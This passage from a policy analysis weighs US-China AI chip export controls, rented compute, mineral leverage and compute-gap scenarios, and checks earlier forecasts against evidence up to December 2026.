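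China could also gain control over the supply of ordinary chips, which run power supplies, sensors and other basic functions. *Chained to China* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that a surge in Chinese production could drive other makers out of business. Data centers need these chips in addition to AI processors, and cars and weapons also depend on them.

Neither side's leverage is permanent. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) describes American self-sufficiency in chipmaking as unrealistic but argues that reserves, approved second suppliers and some new capacity could greatly reduce China's leverage. Chinese minerals seem easier to replace than ASML's most advanced machines in one respect, because several countries already know how to mine and refine such minerals. Replacing them would still take years, and until then Beijing can answer a chip ban by banning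 mineral exports.

### If China regained access to advanced chips

*Recursive Self-Denial* compares two paths for American policy. On the transactional path, Washington lets Chinese companies rent advanced American compute, but only through large American cloud providers. On the strict path, Washington enforces limits on rented compute, curbs smuggling, and withdraws licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip. The table gives Rhodium Group's estimates of how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use, whether owned or rented.

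| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | It grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves China much further behind than access does in either column. But if the second prediction is right, production grows quickly under strict enforcement and slowly under access, and the gap is fivefold under both policies. The case for strict controls over several years therefore depends heavily on how much, if at all, they speed up Chinese chipmaking.

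Renewed access to Western chips would benefit training first, since Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring them for that work. Developers could run more experiments and release flagship models more often, though they would still have much less compute than their American rivals.

Demand for Huawei's chips would probably fall less than Nvidia's supporters hope. Beijing has already discouraged companies from buying American chips that Washington had allowed, and it could require state-backed data centers to buy domestic ones. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. The executive's comments weaken Huang's argument because they suggest that China could use American chips and still build its own.

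Access to more chips might make Chinese developers less likely to publish their models' weights. A company short of chips gains from publishing because others then supply the machines that run the model. With enough compute, it could serve customers worldwide itself and charge them. Some companies would still publish weights to attract users, so the change would probably be gradual.

Renting computing power to Chinese firms gives the United States more leverage than selling them chips. Washington cannot recall a chip once it is in Shanghai, but an American cloud provider can see who is using its machines and end the service. Farrell and Newman's theory predicts that Beijing would also recognize this leverage. The more useful the rented compute became, the more reason Beijing would have to limit reliance on it.

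The effect on safety cooperation is harder to predict. ChinAI argues that tighter chip controls undermine cooperation, particularly if governments one day want to verify AI agreements with devices built into the chips. American inspectors could trust such a device more easily in an Nvidia chip than in a Huawei chip. Anthropic expects better talks when the United States has a large lead, because companies in a close race feel pressure to skip safety work. The record so far does not settle the disagreement. The two governments held their first formal AI talks in 2024, while controls were in force, but they achieved little.

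### If the two sides separated almost completely

Events in November 2026 gave a preview of the other path, separation. The new American rule restricted rented compute and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Companies then went further than the rule required. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks had put loans for related data centers on hold. Separation was still incomplete, since Chinese companies could legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

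Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would widen the compute gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. Chinese developers would probably train fewer large models, take longer over each one and concentrate on small, efficient designs. If American companies also managed to stop distillation, conditions would be close to those under which Anthropic expects a lead of one to two years.

Chinese chipmakers would have the whole domestic market, but this would hardly raise their output in the short run. Demand already exceeds supply, and memory and manufacturing equipment limit Huawei's production. Extra customers would help more slowly, by raising prices and investment and by adding engineers who find faults in the software.

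Open release of Chinese models could increase or decrease. Chinese companies with few chips would have even more reason to let others run their models, and open weights would be one of the few Chinese AI products that American chip controls could not stop. But Beijing has drafted its own export controls, and in a hostile separation it might keep the most capable models at home.

The United States would use up much of its leverage by carrying out the threat. American chip companies would also lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year of a full decoupling, according to Long's model for ITIF. South Korean companies would gain $21 billion, European Union ones $15 billion, Taiwanese ones $14 billion, Japanese ones $12 billion and mainland Chinese ones only $9 billion. Long assumes that Washington would not use its foreign direct product rule to stop other countries' companies from taking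 over the sales. In a real separation it probably would, so China would have fewer suppliers, and America's allies would lose money instead of gaining it. The estimate also covers only chip sales and leaves out the effects of a Chinese ban on minerals.

Under strict controls, safety cooperation would lose most of its commercial and technical contacts. *Recursive Self-Denial* sets out a serious argument for such controls. If AI systems come close to building their own successors, developers may need to slow down, and the United States could safely slow its own companies only if China were slowing too. Strict controls might slow China without an agreement. But Beijing would have little reason to see a one-sided restriction as a safety measure, and an agreement would be easier to verify if the two sides still had some contact.

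Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two cases is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. China would continue to pursue self-reliance regardless.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Several predictions are now old enough to check. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made its forecasts in May. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), published in February, lists assumptions behind American policy that the firm wanted to test, so any that prove wrong are not Rhodium's mistakes.

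| Forecast or assumption | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND: Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025 | The best open models were about three months behind that October | Nearly right |
| RAND: America keeps its advantage in compute | The United States has received about seven times as much since 2022 | Right |
| AI Futures Project: China lags by 3–6 months through 2028 | Three to four months on general indexes, six to seven in cybersecurity | Mostly right so far |
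| AI Futures Project: America has about 75 percent of advanced chips and China 15 percent through 2027 | 72 and 10 percent of compute added since 2022 | Close, but too high for China |
| AI Futures Project: China starts to pool its compute in 2026 | Separate companies still train the leading models | Wrong so far |
| Rhodium Group's list: America can use its dominance to lock in other countries | Gulf companies accepted conditions, but Chinese open models spread widely | Partly right |
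| Rhodium Group's list: America can stop rivals from free riding on its models | Large-scale distillation continued | Wrong so far |

The AI Futures Project predicted the size of the gap about correctly, but it also expected a national project that has not appeared, so the correct number is weak evidence for its reasoning. Either Chinese companies need less compute than the group thought, or they have benefited more from American chips and models.

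In August 2026, Goujon and colleagues predicted that China would match Mythos Preview's hacking abilities within months. That has nearly happened, if Epoch AI's cybersecurity index is a good guide. In October, the index placed the Chinese model GLM-5.3 at the level closed models reached in March or April, around the time Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

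Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead could not be properly tested before November 2026, because Chinese companies could still rent large amounts of advanced compute abroad. If enforcement holds and the lag grows toward a year by 2028, the claim that Chinese developers stayed close through loopholes will be much more plausible. If they are still three or four months behind, either the loopholes mattered less than Anthropic thinks or Chinese companies have found new ones. Researchers will need good data on smuggling and distillation to tell which explanation is right.
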